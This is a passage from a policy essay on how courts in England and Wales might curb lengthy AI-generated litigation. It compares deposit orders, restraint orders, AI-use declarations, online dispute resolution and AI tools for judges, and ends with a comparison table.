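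A deposit order comes closer than a costs order to recreating the restraint that Buckland says AI has removed. Suppose an employee makes nine allegations and the judge thinks four of them are weak. If the judge orders a deposit of £100 on each of the four, the employee can drop them and pay nothing, or pay £400 to keep them all. She has to decide whether each weak allegation is worth £100 of her own money, much as a client used to decide whether one was worth a lawyer's fee. She also gets the judge's reasons for thinking them weak, which might correct a chatbot's overoptimistic advice.

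But deposit orders take a lot of judges' time. A judge has to read the claim, hold a preliminary hearing, ask about the employee's finances and give written reasons, while 70,000 single claims are waiting. A judge who doubted all nine allegations might do better to hear the case. The orders also don't limit the length of claims, since an employee with one good allegation can still describe it in 80 pages.

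Civil restraint orders prevent someone from making further claims or applications without a judge's permission. Judges typically consider them after a person has made several claims or applications that were "totally without merit". DWF describes three levels: a limited order covers the existing case, an extended order covers specified courts, and a general order covers all the civil courts. The firm says they are for persistent and clearly abusive conduct, after other measures have failed.

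Restraint orders are useful against a litigant who owes £20,000 in costs, can't pay it and files another application every week. The opponent no longer has to answer each application, but a judge still has to read the requests for permission, which a chatbot can write as easily as any other filing. The orders also come far too late to stop most AI slop if the people who file it are mostly newcomers, as they were in Cohen-Sasson's American sample.

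### Rules about using AI

The Civil Justice Council, a public body that reviews the civil justice system and advises on improving it, has done the most work on rules for AI. Its working group, chaired by Birss, published its final report at the end of October 2026. The Council had asked the group about lawyers, so its remit did not cover litigants in person.

The group recommended requiring witnesses of fact, who give evidence about what happened, to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the group's aim of making sure that witnesses give evidence "in their own words". Experts could use AI in this way but would have to say so, in enough detail for the opponent and the court to test their evidence. A judge told expert witnesses much the same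 thing in November, according to So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (2026).

The group did not want lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case or skeleton arguments. It also rejected a general requirement to identify the tools they had used, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Carolino (2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*) adds that parties would not need permission to use AI. By contrast, some American states and New South Wales require lawyers to certify how they used AI, Local Government Lawyer reported.

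The report is close to Buckland's position on sanctions. It recommended a new practice direction that would, among other things, give guidance on "the existing sanctions for misuse of AI". The guidance would list judges' existing powers and explain when they might use them. However, the direction is mostly about lawyers, who already answer to regulators.

The witness declaration could affect litigants in person more than anyone intended, since they are usually the main witnesses in their own cases. Buckland's imaginary litigant, who uses AI to write witness statements, could not honestly sign the declaration if it applied to him. A woman with limited English who dictates her story to a chatbot and asks it to put the events in order might not be able to either, since the chatbot has arguably influenced the content. The group said it was concerned with the result of using AI, not with the tool.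 That may help her, but a layperson could find the distinction hard to apply.

None of these declarations would make documents shorter, except that people might write less if they had to do it themselves. A declaration that AI helped with a skeleton argument would be even less useful, because the judge would still have to read the 47 pages.

The group's interim report explained why rules for litigants in person are difficult. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the group thought that discouraging people from using AI would be undesirable because it can help them get justice, and noted that no regulator governs the conduct of litigants in person. Many consultation respondents still asked for guidance, so the final report urged the Council and the committee that writes the civil rules to consider it "as a matter of urgency". Sir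 Geoffrey Vos chaired the Council as master of the rolls, and Birss has presumably inherited that job, so he is well placed to act on his own group's recommendation.

### Online dispute resolution

Vos spent much of his time as master of the rolls promoting online dispute resolution. Under his plan, people would use connected websites that explained their rights and helped them negotiate or mediate, and only unresolved disputes would go to a judge. If this worked, many claims would end before anybody wrote a statement of case.

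Briggs had recommended something similar for the court itself in his 2016 review. An online court would guide people without lawyers through their grievance and turn it into a simple claim that the judge and the opponent could understand. A tenant might state how much deposit she paid, when she paid it and why the landlord said he was keeping it. Each answer would go in a box that accepts a few hundred characters. She could still use a chatbot, but the limits would prevent her from submitting a long argument about American contract law.

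Using a form is a better way to get short documents than telling people to be proportionate, because people can see from it what matters. It suits disputes over deposits, unpaid bills and parking charges better than boundary disputes. People who struggle with computers would need help, as Briggs recognised in 2016.

Progress has been slow. The county court began testing an online process for small claims in August 2017, but Parliament did not pass the law creating a committee to write rules for online proceedings until 2022. The committee started work in 2023, and regulations defined its powers about two years later. In May 2026, Briggs said the committee had drafted rules, which drew broad support in a consultation, but had not yet issued final ones. He cited the delay as a warning not to take as long over AI.

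### AI for judges and court staff

Courts can also use AI to handle AI-generated litigation. Judges have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026). That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a published decision that he had used it. He used it to summarise the parties' documents and did all the evaluation himself. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, said a year later that her department was adopting transcription and case-summary tools for judges. She was worried about courts being "stuck in the analogue age" while large law firms use the latest AI, according to *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026).

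In October 2026 Birss issued a statement describing the judiciary's approach to AI as "cautious but positive". Pilots had tested AI for summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off. A judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

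These safeguards are sensible, but they limit how much reading AI can save. Birss told the legal regulators that AI can safely summarise text you already know. A judge dealing with slop wants a summary of text that nobody at the court has read. Somebody would have to look at all 300 pages of a filing to verify that a two-page summary left out nothing important. AI can help with narrower tasks, such as finding repeated passages or listing citations that match no real case, because a judge can check those results quickly.

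Briggs thinks overworked courts will need AI's help. But he said that using it for summaries, research and case management would not raise productivity nearly enough to cope with the claims he expects. Replacing judges with it might, and he calls that a "democratic question" for the public and taxpayers to answer. He guesses that people would accept a robot's decision about a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would still want a human judge if they could lose their home, their liberty or contact with their children.

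He also doubted that having a judge approve an AI's draft would settle the matter. If the AI planned the decision and wrote the reasons for a judge to review, litigants might not feel that a human had decided their case. Judges might also lose the skills they need to notice a bad draft. Birss has said that AI would need "some proper legislative basis" before it could decide cases in place of judges, so courts can't adopt this solution alone. Buckland's own 2025 lecture included a more limited version of it, with a larger role for AI in small claims.

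There is little public evidence yet on how well the more modest tools work. Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation found 45 AI tools in use or development across civil and family justice and advice services. Only seven had a publicly available evaluation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*. Jones reports that courts and tribunals were using 12 of the tools, for jobs such as transcription, scheduling and processing forms. Many claims about time saved or user satisfaction came without a published method.

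Sargeant found no study of how AI affected people in the UK whose cases it had helped to process. No evaluation of a UK tool tested whether human oversight works, although the judiciary's statement relies on that oversight. A judge with 20 files to get through may approve a summary without checking it properly, and the litigant would probably never find out.

AI may also increase the number of claims faster than it helps courts to decide them. The Law Society predicts that AI agents could spot a person's legal problem before the person does, then pursue the case for them (Hilborne, 2026, *Agentic AI could become "default doorway" into justice system*). Its researchers said the justice system was not yet using such agents, but claimants can buy new software much sooner than courts can.

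### Which measures work well with costs orders?

The table compares costs orders with the other options. "Before" means a measure takes effect before the other side has to read the document.

| Measure | Before or after the reading? | Works on people without money? | What it reduces | Burden on honest litigants | Needs a rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs orders | After, unless a warning comes first | Hardly | Length and false content, if the judge finds the conduct unreasonable | Fear of a large bill | No |
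| Page limit, with refusal of longer documents | Before | Yes | Length | Small in simple cases | Yes, for a general limit |
| Higher court fees | Before | Not if the court waives the fee | Number of claims, good and bad | Heavy | Yes |
| Strike-out | After | Yes | Hopeless claims | Some risk to good claims that are badly written | No |
| Deposit orders | After the first documents | Partly | Weak arguments | Moderate | Not in employment tribunals |
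| Civil restraint orders | After several bad claims or applications | Yes | Repeated meritless filings | Very small | No |
| AI declarations by witnesses | Before | Yes | Evidence that AI has altered | Hard on people who need help with writing | Yes |
| Online dispute resolution | Before | Yes | Length and number of hearings | Hard on people who struggle with computers | Yes |
| AI help for judges | After | Yes | The court's own reading time | Risk that a summary misses something | No, unless AI replaces judges |

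Page limits combine best with costs orders, because the judge can count pages instead of deciding whether a document was proportionate. If the limit is five pages and a litigant sends 60, the other side's solicitor may read the extra 55 before the court refuses them. At two minutes a page and £250 an hour, that would cost about £458. The judge can see that the litigant broke a clear rule and roughly what it cost, and can order him to pay if he understood the limit and broke it again. Usually no order would be necessary, because the court would refuse the extra pages and the solicitor would learn not to read them.

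Deposit orders in employment tribunals can already lead to costs orders. If the county court had similar orders for small claims, a judge could warn a litigant about one bad argument without threatening the whole claim. The procedure would have to be very quick, perhaps a short written decision without a hearing, or it would cost more than the argument was worth.

Civil restraint orders are a useful backup against the few persistent litigants whom costs orders can't deter. Higher fees are poorly suited to the problem because they would discourage the same cautious people who already worry about paying the other side's costs, and *Unison* suggests that many of those people would have good claims. A general requirement to declare AI use would mostly create another issue for the parties to dispute.

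The guidance that the Civil Justice Council wants for litigants in person could achieve much of what Buckland's opening warning would. A single page sent to both sides with the claim form could state the page limit, explain how to check a citation and say that a judge may order costs against someone who ignores a direct instruction.
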